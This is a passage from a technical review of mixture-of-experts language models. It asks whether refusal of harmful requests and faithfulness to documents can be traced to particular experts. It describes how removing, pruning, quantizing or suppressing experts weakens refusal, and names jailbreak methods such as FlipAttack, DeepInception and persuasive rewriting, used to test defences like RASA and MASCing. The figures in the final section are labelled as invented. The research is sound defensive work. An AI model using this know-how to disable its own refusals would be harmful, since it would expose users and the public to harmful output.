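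Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues then fixed every setting and tested the repair on 889 new requests. Lowering $k$ alone raised harmful replies by 21.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 5.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10.3 in OLMoE. With the repair, the rises were 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The DeepSeek result failed the test they had set in advance, which required ruling out a rise of 3 points or more.

The repair works even though more than 95% of the tokens that Qwen1.5-MoE writes still use fewer experts. Most of the effect must therefore arise while the model reads the request or begins its answer. The researchers protected these two stages separately to see which one matters. The last token of the prompt counts as part of the answer's beginning, because the model picks its first word there.

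| Where the model runs all its usual experts | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| On the prompt, except its last token | +9.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |
| On the last prompt token and the opening | +7.0 | +2.3 | +8.9 |
| On both | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 |

In OLMoE, nearly all of the effect on refusal comes from using fewer experts while the model reads the request. In Qwen1.5-MoE, using fewer experts while the model generates its response also contributes. SteerMoE's contrast for refusal can't detect experts that matter only while the model reads the request.

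Two other ways of running fewer experts give further evidence that the opening of the reply matters. Threshold skipping drops an expert whose weight is small compared with the top expert's, while top-p routing adds experts until their combined weight reaches a set level. In Qwen1.5-MoE, both ran about 2.9 experts per token while writing the reply, but at the last prompt token, threshold skipping ran 3.4 on average and top-p routing ran 2.4. The share of harmful replies fell by 1.9 points with threshold skipping, which could be chance, and rose by 30.1 points with top-p routing. Top-p routing also reduced accuracy more, so the difference at the last prompt token may not explain the whole gap in harmful replies.

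The researchers also ran a mediation test of the kind Vig and colleagues introduced. At the last prompt token, lowering $k$ moves the model's internal vector towards its typical position for harmless requests. In Qwen1.5-MoE, undoing only that movement removed 97% of the rise that comes from the first word, and in OLMoE it removed 71%. The same correction along random directions left the rise in place. Imposing the movement on the intact model reproduced all of the rise in Qwen1.5-MoE and 75% in OLMoE. In these two models, running fewer experts seems to make a harmful request look slightly more harmless.

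These results don't rule out a role for experts in refusing later in the reply, because a refusal already under way may continue even with fewer experts. When the intact Qwen1.5-MoE wrote the first eight tokens and the reduced model then reread the prompt and continued the reply, harmful replies rose by only 1.1 points.

The first word doesn't always determine whether a model refuses. In DeepSeek-MoE, halving the experts raised the rate of harmful replies by 13.8 points, but using the reduced model for only the first word lowered it by 6.6 points. When a jailbreak prompt dictated how the reply should begin, the repair failed in Ling-lite, where the rate rose by 12.5 points with the repair and 6.8 points without it.

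### Deleting experts and storing weights in fewer bits

Permanent deletion seems closer to suppression, since the router can never choose the deleted experts. But engineers usually decide which experts to delete by scoring them on sample texts. If those texts contain few refusals, an expert that is active mainly in refusals will score low and be deleted, so the deletion unintentionally becomes partly targeted.

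Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*. When they deleted or merged experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and a model from Baidu, the effects on safety and fairness depended heavily on the proportion of safety data. Merging gave the least stable results. They also found that apparent improvements on a benchmark could hide larger changes in the model's replies.

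Average scores can miss damage to refusal because refusals are a small part of most text collections. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) points out that choosing experts by one overall measure can hide severe damage in minority domains.

Deleting experts can also damage a model so much that its refusals are no longer informative. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts using the method of Lasby and colleagues. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 30.0 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and 51.9 in OLMoE, so they left the method out of their safety comparison. The damage may be smaller in larger models. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found that deleting 25% of the experts in Qwen3-30B with the same method was nearly lossless, except on tasks that required generating text. With 50% deleted, the model's score on writing email templates fell by 25 points.

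Cutting whole layers from small language models had a much clearer effect. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that refusal of unsafe prompts fell in every model family, from 66–97% to 29–51%. Nobody chose those layers for their link to refusal, so a large fall in refusal after removing a large part of a model is weak evidence that the part specialised in refusing.

Quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, disturbs a model without removing any experts. The evidence on how it affects safety is mixed. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, for the view that quantizing weights is nearly neutral in most models. Szentmiklossy and colleagues found quantization generally more stable than removing or merging experts, but not neutral. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, in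 *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, found that it consistently reduced safety.

Quantizing the key-value cache, which stores attention data about earlier tokens, can also weaken refusal, even though it removes none of the model's weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, which is little sign of general damage.

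### How large a targeted effect would stand out?

On plain requests, the SafeStart results give a fairly low baseline for judging targeted ablation. When the models ran about half their usual experts, harmful replies rose by at most 10.6 points and refusals on XSTest fell by at most 7.5. The 20-point fall from targeting experts in SAFEx is well above both. The difference is especially clear in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where masking 12 pairs directly changes at most 12 of the 384 expert selections per token. Lowering $k$ from 8 to 6 removes 96 of them, but refusals on XSTest fell by only half a point.

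This counts against the idea that any disturbance of the experts would lower refusal by 20 points, but it isn't a matched control. Lowering $k$ affects every layer and token but always drops the lowest-scoring selected experts, while masking can remove the highest-scoring one. Removing twelve important experts could easily matter more than dropping 96 marginal selections, even if those twelve have no special connection with refusal. The prompts and scoring also differed, and SafeStart used a later release of Qwen3.

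Smaller effects are harder to interpret. The falls of 10 and 12 points that Siddiky reports in Mixtral are close to the largest changes from halving the number of experts on plain requests, and SafeStart did not test Mixtral. A change of 3 points or less could be ordinary variation between runs.

Under a jailbreak prompt, the rise in harmful replies needed to distinguish targeted suppression from simply removing experts depends on the model. Harmful replies rose by 18.4 points when Qwen1.5-MoE lost one expert in four and by 36.0 points when OLMoE ran half its experts, so a 20-point rise after targeted suppression would barely exceed the first figure and fall short of the second. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, harmful replies fell with six experts and fell further with four, so even a 10-point rise after targeted suppression would be hard to attribute to removal alone.

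## Retraining selected experts as a converse test

If a few experts are responsible for a safety failure, retraining only those experts should repair it, and retraining an equal number of others should not. Both results are necessary, because a repair that works with any set of experts does not show where the failure was.

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained selected experts using a method called RASA. This made three models refuse nearly all of the jailbreaks they were trained on. But in OLMoE, retraining random experts worked just as well on those jailbreaks, and the two approaches differed mainly in their side effects.

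### How RASA selects and retrains experts

RASA pairs a plain harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that the model answers. For each expert, Liang and colleagues subtract its selection rate on the refused prompts from its rate on the successful jailbreaks, which is SteerMoE's risk difference computed on different texts. They call the experts with the largest differences "safety-critical". These experts are selected more often when refusal fails, whereas SAFEx's control experts are supposed to produce refusals.

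As in SAFEx, the paired prompts share an aim but differ in wording. The three jailbreak methods used scrambled text, nested fiction and persuasive rewriting, so an expert that processes scrambled text would show a large difference between the paired prompts regardless of its role in the failure.

RASA then trains the selected experts to refuse the jailbreak prompts, with the router and all other experts frozen. Suppose a layer has an expert A that helps with harmful requests and an expert B that refuses them, and the router sends jailbreaks to A. If the router were trainable, training could either change A or keep A the same and send jailbreaks to B. Both solutions would score perfectly on the training prompts, but with the second, a new jailbreak that reaches A would still succeed. Freezing the router largely prevents the second solution, although retraining an early expert can still shift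 the routing in later layers.

Next, RASA freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a jailbreak like its plain counterpart. For each layer, it averages the routing probabilities over the refused prompts ($\bar p_{\ell,i}$ for expert $i$ in layer $\ell$) and over the jailbreaks ($\bar q_{\ell,i}$), and reduces the distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\sum_{i}\bar p_{\ell,i}\,\log\frac{\bar p_{\ell,i}}{\bar q_{\ell,i}}$$

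where $n$ is the number of layers. The two steps alternate for three rounds.

Most of the increase in harmless replies comes from training the experts. In OLMoE, training only the experts still made 88% to 100% of replies harmless on the jailbreak used in training. When only the router was trained, 18% of replies were harmless on FlipAttack (the scrambled text) and 8% on DeepInception (the nested fiction).

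### Safety, over-refusal and general ability

The table shows the models before and after RASA, with training data that included all three jailbreak methods. The jailbreak columns give the percentage of replies that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless, on 100 requests not used in training. Over-refusal is the percentage of safe but sensitive-sounding XSTest questions that the model declined, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

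| Model | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 47 → 100 | 10 → 100 | 24 → 98 | 17 → 24 | 38 → 42 | 62 → 71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 → 100 | 4 → 100 | 9 → 100 | 5 → 24 | 74 → 81 | 94 → 92 |

Mixtral reached at least 97%, with over-refusal of about 19%. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored OLMoE slightly lower, at 93% to 96%. Liang and colleagues don't claim that the models became more capable, since the training data included nothing that would teach mathematics or general knowledge.

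The repair helped much less often when Liang and colleagues trained on one jailbreak method and tested on the other two. Two of the 12 such comparisons across OLMoE and Qwen3 rose by nearly 50 points. The other ten moved by 10 points or less, and six of those fell. Liang and colleagues suggest that different jailbreaks partly share the same critical experts, but if those experts were the main cause of the failure, repairing them should have helped more often.

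### Changing a route or changing an expert

Liang and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training relies on rerouting. They recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading each jailbreak prompt, then forced the retrained models to use those experts on the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmless replies for RASA and for full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter.

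| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routes | Full fine-tuning, original routes | RASA, own routes | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Restoring the original routes removed between half and three-quarters of the improvement from full fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a safety score can rise largely because routing changed. Further evidence comes from an attack designed to avoid the retrained experts, which succeeded 60% of the time against full fine-tuning and 12% against RASA.

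Liang and colleagues go further and describe full fine-tuning as bypassing the critical experts. Their measurements make this unlikely as the main explanation, because full fine-tuning reduced the use of those experts by only 15% to 18%. Full fine-tuning also trains the experts and the router together, so the experts on the new routes may have learned to refuse. Restoring the old routes would then send prompts away from those experts. This test also favors RASA, whose experts learned to refuse while the original router was in place.

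*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, where further training destroys refusal. When OLMoE was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries mixed with some harmful examples, unsafe replies to harmful requests rose from 0% to 62%. Penalizing changes in how the router treats harmful requests held the figure to 5%. The penalty may have preserved refusal by preserving the routes. However, the router's scores are $z = Wh$, where $h$ is its input vector, so the penalty also limits changes in $h$. It may instead have worked by preserving the model's internal representation of a harmful request, with the routes staying the same as a consequence.

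### Random experts also repair the model

Liang and colleagues repeated RASA with equally many randomly chosen experts. These are the results for OLMoE when FlipAttack was the only jailbreak in training, in per cent:

| Parameters trained | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Over-refusal | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 10 | 24 | 17 | 73 |
| Selected experts | 100 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 74 |
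| Random experts | 100 | 96 | 84 | 34 | 60 |
| All parameters | 99 | 100 | 98 | 72 | 44 |

Retraining random experts worked as well as retraining the selected ones against FlipAttack, and far better against the two jailbreaks not used in training. It also led to more refusals of safe questions and a lower score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When the training used one of the other two jailbreaks, random experts again matched the selected ones on it, and the refusal rate on safe questions rose to 84% or more.

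So the second half of the converse test failed. It isn't very surprising that random experts can learn to refuse, because training one expert in eight changes, on average, 16 of the 128 experts that OLMoE selects for each token.

Liang and colleagues argue instead that the random experts only appear to repair the model and that the gain comes mainly from disturbed routing. But the random experts went through the same procedure as the selected ones, with the router frozen during training, and the paper reports no test that restores their original routes. If the repair persisted with those routes restored, the random experts would contribute to refusal as much as the selected ones do.

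A simpler explanation fits the whole table. RASA selects experts that run more on text in a particular jailbreak style and trains them to refuse. The model then refuses requests in that style, changes little on other jailbreaks, and rarely refuses ordinary questions, which use the selected experts less. Random experts run on text of every kind, so retraining them makes the model refuse more of everything. On this account, selection is useful because it keeps the side effects small, but the selected experts needn't have caused the failure. Harmless questions in the FlipAttack style would test this, because if the repaired model refused them, it would have learned to refuse the style.

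The selected set is also larger than "a few experts" suggests. RASA makes a new selection for each training batch, and over all batches it picked 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. Between 86% and 96% of them were in the first four layers, so training reached at least about 200 of the 256 experts there. The paper elsewhere describes the selection as the top 10% to 15% of each layer, which doesn't fit these counts. When Liang and colleagues ranked experts by their average difference over all batches, the top 128 were spread almost evenly over the 16 layers. Many of the early experts therefore stood out only in some batches. SAFEx's repeated sampling is meant to discard such experts.

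Two further tests are weaker evidence for the selection than they seem. Restoring the selected experts to their original weights cut harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts cut them only to 92%. But retraining had not changed most of those random experts, so restoring them had no effect. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%. Both results show that the new refusals depend on the experts that Liang and colleagues retrained, but not what those experts did before retraining.

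### Repairs in dense models

Research on dense models had already found that successfully changing a fact by editing a layer is poor evidence that the layer stored it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to estimate which layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, stored each of 652 facts. They then rewrote the facts by editing one layer at a time. At the layer that the editing method normally uses, success correlated slightly negatively with the tracing result (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained only about 0.1% more.

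The experiment in Wang and Veitch (2025), *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, is even closer to the RASA case. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple change, heads chosen for their link to truthfulness worked clearly better than random heads. When Wang and Veitch optimized the change for each set, random heads were often just as good. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Retraining an expert is a very flexible change, so we should expect that many sets of experts could learn the same refusal.

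Training can also move a behaviour. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked which components two dense models relied on during fine-tuning. Many of the important ones changed, even on a task where the model was already more than 85% accurate. The feed-forward networks changed much less than the attention steps. That is mildly reassuring for experts, which are feed-forward networks, but we still can't infer the behaviour's original location from the retrained model.

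### Repair by changing routes across layers

The opposite approach keeps every expert's weights fixed and changes the routing. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to defend seven models against multi-turn jailbreaks.

Their method tries to capture combinations of experts that separate counts can't show. Suppose expert A in layer 10 and expert B in layer 20 each run on half of the tokens, whether the model refuses or complies. In refusals they run on the same half, and in harmful replies on opposite halves. Each expert has a risk difference of zero. For the pair, however, the difference is

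$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid \text{refuse}) - P(A \text{ and } B \mid \text{comply}) = 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$$

MASCing trains a small network called an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before, instead of counting combinations. At each token, the LSTM receives the router scores of every expert in every layer, including experts the router did not select. It learns to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from jailbreak conversations that led to a harmful reply. Te Lintelo and colleagues then search for a small set of fixed adjustments to the router scores that makes the LSTM predict a refusal, and apply them while the language model reads the prompt.

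On average, the share of conversations without a harmful reply rose from 52.5% to 83.9%, compared with 58.4% for SteerMoE. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 3.3 points, and accuracy on three general tests fell by 3.8 points. Against an attacker that adapted to each reply, the defence's success rate in three models rose from 30.7% to 74.3%.

Controls on two of the models show where the gain comes from. The figures are the percentage of conversations without a harmful reply.

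| Version | Phi-3.5-MoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.6 | 47.2 |
| MASCing | 80.8 | 89.2 |
| Same adjustments on other experts in the same layers | 56.3 | 45.7 |
| Same adjustments on experts anywhere in the model | 51.6 | 41.1 |
| LSTM trained on tokens in random order | 64.1 | 57.7 |
| Simpler network without token order or layer combinations | 62.4 | 55.2 |

Removing the order of the tokens lowered performance by 17 to 32 points, and also removing the combinations of layers within each token lowered it by only about 2 more. The defence therefore offers little evidence that dependencies between layers matter. Combinations might matter more when the token order is intact, but no control tested this. The adjustments are also one fixed number per layer-expert pair, so they can't directly express a rule such as "use B only after A".

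Moving the adjustments to other experts removed the whole benefit, a much clearer result than RASA's random control gave. But Wang and Veitch's simple change also failed on random heads, while a change trained for those heads succeeded. The equivalent test here would be to pick random experts and search for the best adjustments to those experts' scores.

In Qwen3, RASA stopped nearly all the jailbreaks it was tested on by modifying experts, and MASCing stopped most of the jailbreaks in its tests by changing only the routing. The jailbreaks differed, but if either kind of change can repair a model, success with one doesn't show whether the original fault was in the experts or the routing.

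### Controls for the retraining test

As with CEFT, a successful repair shows only that training the chosen experts can produce the behaviour. Suppressing the experts in the original model would address this, as it would for Router Lens. The experts RASA selects run more often when a jailbreak succeeds. If they help cause that success, suppressing them should make the original model refuse more jailbreaks than suppressing matched random experts does.

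The retraining comparison needs a better control than random experts. Researchers could select experts that run more often on harmless requests written in the jailbreak style, retrain them in the same way, and compare the two repairs at the same rate of over-refusal. If both sets worked equally well, RASA's selection would have found experts that respond to the jailbreak style. If RASA's experts needed much less training, or retraining them did less harm to the model's other behavior, it would be more plausible that they already had a special part in the failure.

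Even then, nobody would know the failure's true location in an ordinary model. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, avoids this problem by fixing which parameters will store the knowledge before the model sees the data. A similar test for experts would train a small model to confine its refusal behaviour to known experts, damage those experts, and then compare retraining them with retraining others. If retraining the wrong experts restored refusal just as well, a successful repair could not be used to locate a failure in any other model.

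## How the experiments compare, and what a stronger one would need

Four of the studies suppressed experts to test a claim, each with a different design. Fayyaz and colleagues (SteerMoE) and Bai and colleagues (Router Lens) tested claims about faithfulness, while *SAFEx* and Siddiky's Mixtral study tested claims about refusal.

| | SteerMoE, faithfulness | Router Lens | SAFEx | Mixtral study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
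| Contrast set | Questions with and without a passage | None, only questions with documents | Plain and disguised harmful requests | Ten benign and ten harmful prompts |
| Selection rule | Largest risk difference | Most used by the retrained router | In every top list for plain requests, but not in every one for disguised requests | Largest gap in use or in gradient |
| Share of layer-expert pairs changed | 2% to 43% | Probably 12.5% and 25% | 0.2% to 0.8% | 2% |
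| Intervention | Suppression in two models, suppression plus forced activation in four | Suppression | Suppression | Suppression |
| Control set | Experts ranked by log-odds, in one model | Experts that the original router favoured | 15 experts from a simpler ranking, in one model | None |
| Off-target measure | MCTest | None with masking | None | None |
| Scoring | Accuracy on each test | Exact match | Refusal rate, no method described | "Restricted" or "non-restricted" |

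Every study compared a model before and after suppressing experts. This comparison is enough to show that removing a particular set of experts changed the score, if the change is larger than the variation between runs. Siddiky's results barely meet that condition, and Bai and colleagues' results apply only to models with retrained routers.

To show that the chosen experts matter more than others, researchers need a control set that the model uses as often as the chosen ones. None of the four studies has one, though the 15 experts in SAFEx come closest. Researchers also need to test other abilities while the experts are off, to show that the experts matter for one behaviour in particular. Only Fayyaz and colleagues did so, and their reading test supplies a story with each question, so it wouldn't reveal lost knowledge.

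Suppressing experts can't show that they are sufficient for a behaviour. The closest evidence of sufficiency comes from SteerMoE's safety experiments, which forced certain experts to activate, but this may only have made apologies more likely.

### Do larger interventions have larger effects?

Models with a larger share of masked or changed pairs did not consistently show larger effects in these studies. In SAFEx, the share of masked pairs is four times as high in Mixtral as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, yet refusals fell by about 20 points in both. In SteerMoE's faithfulness tests, GPT-OSS-120B gained 10.6 points on average with 2% of its pairs changed, while Mixtral gained 4.2 points with 43% changed. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the share changed and the average gain is −0.09, practically zero. This correlation is weak evidence of how changing more pairs would affect any one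 model, because Fayyaz and colleagues chose the number of experts separately for each.

The share of pairs is also a crude measure of size, since suppressing an expert that never runs changes nothing. A better measure is the share of expert selections that the suppression removes:

$$\text{size}(S) = \frac{\sum_{(\ell,i)\in S} u_{\ell,i}}{n\,k}$$

Here $u_{\ell,i}$ is the share of tokens on which expert $i$ in layer $\ell$ normally runs, $n$ is the number of layers with experts and $k$ is the number of experts per token. By this measure, masking the 12 pairs in SAFEx removes at most 3% of the selections in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Running six experts instead of eight removes 25%, but hardly changed refusals of plain requests in tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues. So the choice of experts to remove can matter more than the number removed.

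Sometimes one expert accounts for the whole effect of a group. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), blocking a single expert linked to time lowered the measured probability on relevant prompts by 33.7%. Blocking a cluster of 100 experts that included it lowered the probability by 33.4%. A researcher who tested only the cluster would have wrongly attributed the effect to all 100 experts.

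### Errors in judging refusal

The scoring method can change the size of an effect, and even its direction. The same reply can count as a refusal under one method and as compliance under another:

| Reply to a harmful request | Search for refusal phrases | Safety classifier | Siddiky's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" | Refusal | Safe | Restricted |
| A refusal in unusual words | Compliance | Safe | Restricted |
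| An apology followed by real help | Refusal | Harmful | Non-restricted |
| Repetitive nonsense | Compliance | Probably safe | Restricted |
| A vague answer with no useful detail | Compliance | Often harmful | Restricted |

The SAFEx preprint doesn't describe how the researchers counted refusals, so readers can't tell how much of the 20-point fall could come from replies that neither refuse nor help. SteerMoE detected refusals with a classifier for harmful requests but with a phrase search for harmless ones. It reports that every model complied with every harmless instruction, but the phrase search may have missed refusals in unusual words.

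The best evidence on classifier error comes from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues. Two people labelled 587 replies without knowing which version of the model had written them. They agreed on 97.3%, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their labels gave the 13.6-point rise in harmful replies from Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 18.4 points using Llama Guard 3's labels.

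This gap is more worrying than an ordinary error rate. Suppose a classifier flags a share $s$ of the truly harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If the true rate of harmful replies rises from $p$ to $p'$, the measured rate rises by

$$(s - f)\,(p' - p)$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, a true rise of 10 points would be measured as 8.5 points. If $s$ and $f$ stay the same, these errors can only shrink an effect. Llama Guard 3 overstated the effect, so if the human labels are right, its errors must have become more common when the model ran fewer experts. This is probably because the reduced model gave more vague or partial answers, which the classifier often counts as harmful.

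Researchers therefore can't use an error rate measured on ordinary replies to correct the result of an ablation. They need human labels for replies from both the intact and the altered model, and the labellers shouldn't know which model wrote each reply. Siddiky mentions neither blinding nor a second labeller. Researchers also need to check prompts where the classifier's label stayed the same, because checking only those where it changed finds false changes but misses real ones the classifier overlooked.

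A second classifier helps less than human labels, because two classifiers can make the same mistake. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier both measured a rise in harmful replies from Qwen1.5-MoE, but their agreement didn't show that Llama Guard 3's figure for the rise was too high.

### Errors in judging faithfulness

Exact match has the opposite weakness to a lenient classifier, since it rejects correct answers with extra words. Bai and colleagues compared it with the judgement of Qwen3-32B on three versions of OLMoE, all trained to answer questions from documents:

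| Training method | NQ-Swap, exact match | NQ-Swap, judge | ConfiQA, exact match | ConfiQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 88.3 | 91.9 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| Experts picked by the original router | 91.4 | 93.6 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Experts picked by the retrained router | 90.5 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 91.5 |

The judge's scores are 1.9 to 5.0 points higher than the exact-match scores, depending on the method. On NQ-Swap, training the experts picked by the retrained router beats training all parameters by 2.2 points on exact match but by only 0.5 on the judge's scores. Small differences between methods can therefore come from how the answers are scored.

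These models had learned to give short answers, so exact match should suit them. The gap could be much wider in a model that never learned to do this or no longer does it. If masking experts made a model answer in full sentences again, its exact-match score would fall even if every answer still followed the document.

Sorting answers into the document's answer, the remembered answer, and anything else would reveal such changes. Searching for the two names would be enough to sort most full-sentence answers, but it would fail on "The document says Google, but Apple developed the iPod", which contains both. A person or a language model would have to judge those replies.

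### A stronger test, with invented numbers

Suppose researchers want to know whether 20 layer-expert pairs help a model follow a document. The results in the rest of this section are invented.

They choose the 20 pairs on one dataset, comparing questions that follow a relevant passage with the same questions after an unrelated passage of equal length. They then fix these pairs and the scoring, and test on 400 questions from another dataset, each with a document that contradicts an answer the model has learned. The second dataset matters because an expert that only handles the format of the first should have no special effect there.

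The intact model gives the document's answer to 320 questions (80%). With the 20 pairs suppressed, it does so for 232 (58%), a drop of 22 percentage points.

The next step is to check whether chance in the choice of questions could explain the fall. Suppose 100 answers change from faithful to unfaithful and 12 change the other way. By McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, chance alone would almost never produce so uneven a split. The 95% margin of error on the fall is about 4.7 points, so the true fall is probably between 17 and 27 points.

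### Matched random sets and the permutation test

Removing any 20 experts that the model uses this often might cause the same 22-point fall. To test this, the researchers draw 99 matched random sets. For each chosen expert, they list the five experts in the same layer with the closest frequency of use on the test questions, and pick one at random. This allows about 95 trillion sets, minus those that include the same expert twice.

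Control experts need to be matched to the targeted experts by how often the router selects them. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* compared its targeted suppression with random suppression of the same number of experts, which had no measurable effect. But the experts in one of its model's layers are numbered past 1,000, so a random expert will rarely run on a given prompt, and suppressing any frequently used expert will seem to have a special effect by comparison. Even among the four experts that the paper had linked to a category, two had almost no effect when suppressed, because the router seldom selected them for the test prompts.

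If a chosen expert is the one used most often in its layer, the researchers could ablate two others in its place whose combined use matches it. They should also compare the experts' gating weights and output lengths, which frequency of use doesn't measure. Mixtral is a poor model for this test because each layer has only eight experts to choose from.

The 99 random sets lower faithful answers by 6 points on average, and none lowers them by as much as 22. The effect specific to the chosen experts is then

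$$22 - 6 = 16 \text{ points}$$

The permutation test compares the chosen set with the random ones. If the selection method had found nothing special, the chosen set would be like any other of the 100, and would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing the largest fall. In general, with $m$ random sets,

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}$$

where $b$ is the number of random sets whose effect is at least as large as that of the chosen set. Here $b = 0$ and $m = 99$, so $p = 1/100$. If one random set had also caused a fall of 22 points, $p$ would be 2/100. With only three random sets, as in SteerMoE's safety control, $p$ can't go below 1/4. Running the chosen set, the 99 random sets and the intact model on 400 questions takes 40,400 replies, which is affordable for a small model.

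The test is only approximate, because the researchers built the random sets around the chosen one. It also has to account for every choice they made after seeing results. If they tried five set sizes and reported the one with the largest effect, they should also take the largest effect across those five sizes for each random comparison. Otherwise they are comparing the best of five results with single random results, which can make the chosen experts look more unusual than they are.

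A convincing result needs both a p-value, to test whether ablating other experts would have had the same effect on these questions, and a margin of error, to judge whether the effect would hold on other questions.

### Off-target measures

The 16 points show that the choice of experts matters, but not that those experts are specific to faithfulness, since they might help the model answer any question. The most useful off-target measure is therefore performance on the same 400 questions without the documents, when the model has to answer from memory.

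If correct answers from memory went from 400 to 396, a fall of 1 point, "no significant change" would be a weak conclusion, because a small or noisy test can miss a real loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used a stricter rule for changes in harmful replies, calling a change equivalent to zero only if its entire 90% confidence interval lay within 3 points of zero.

Suppose the intact model answers 280 of the 400 questions correctly and the altered model answers 276, because 12 answers become wrong and 8 become right. The interval for the change would run from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.8, and the result would pass the memory test. If 22 answers became wrong and 18 became right, the net fall would be the same, but the interval would extend to a fall of 3.6 points and the result would fail. Answers can become right only if the intact model got some wrong, so the researchers should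 use all the questions from the second dataset for this measure, including those whose answers the model doesn't know.

They should also report how often the suppressed experts run on the off-target questions. Herbst and colleagues tested experts on prompts written for other experts in the same layer, and in 80% of cases the router didn't select the expert. Suppressing an expert that never runs on a test can hardly lower the score. Good results on such a test would show that the expert isn't needed there, but not whether its work on other text is specific to documents.

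The main test also shows what replaces the faithful answers. Suppose 100 answers stop being faithful, and 85 of them become the remembered answer while 15 become something else. That would suggest that the model had shifted from using the document to using its memory, rather than being damaged in general.

### Suppressing experts singly and together

The researchers next suppress each of the 20 experts alone. The joint effect of 22 points could arise in several ways:

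| Effect of each expert alone | Effect of all 20 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 point each | 22 points | The contributions add up |
| Zero for every expert | 22 points | The experts back one another up |
| 22 points for one, zero for the rest | 22 points | One expert accounts for the effect |
| 22 points each | 22 points | The experts work in a chain, and breaking any link is enough |

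With 400 questions, it would be hard to tell an effect of 1 point from zero. A finer measure is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$\log P(\text{document's answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

This measure can detect a weaker preference for the document even when the model's answer stays the same. It needs no judge, but it covers only the two wordings that the researchers supply.

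### Restoring the experts

Lifting the suppression completely must bring the model back to 80%, so doing so only checks that the software works. Restoring only part of what suppression removed is more informative.

Suppression removes the chosen experts' outputs and adds those of substitute experts. To separate these effects, the researchers can keep the substitutes active and add the chosen experts' outputs back at their normal weights. If faithful answers return to about 80%, the loss of those outputs caused the drop. If they stay near 58%, the substitutes probably caused it, and the chosen experts may have little to do with faithfulness. Adding the outputs back makes the layer's total output larger than usual, so the researchers should repeat the test with the matched random sets.

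Researchers can also restore the ablated experts only while the model processes the prompt, or only while it generates the answer. If restoring them during the prompt brings back most of the faithful answers, the experts probably help the model find or weigh the evidence before it starts to answer.

None of this shows that the experts are sufficient for faithfulness. To test this, the researchers could moderately increase the chosen experts' weights on the 80 questions that the intact model didn't answer from the document. If many more of those answers became faithful than when the weights of random sets of experts were increased, that would show that the chosen experts can produce faithfulness where it was absent.

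### What each outcome would mean

| Chosen experts | Matched random sets | Answers from memory | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers fall by 22 points | Fall by 6 | Unchanged | The experts contribute to following documents |
| Fall by 22 | Fall by 6 | Fall by about 22 | The experts help with answering questions in general |
| Fall by 22 | Fall by 20 | Any result | Losing any experts used this often has much the same effect |
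| Rise by 10 | No change | Unchanged | The experts favoured memory over the document |
| Rise by 10 | No change | Fall sharply | The experts helped with recall, and the model now has only the document |
| Fall by 2 | Fall by 2 | Unchanged | No sign that the model depends on these experts |

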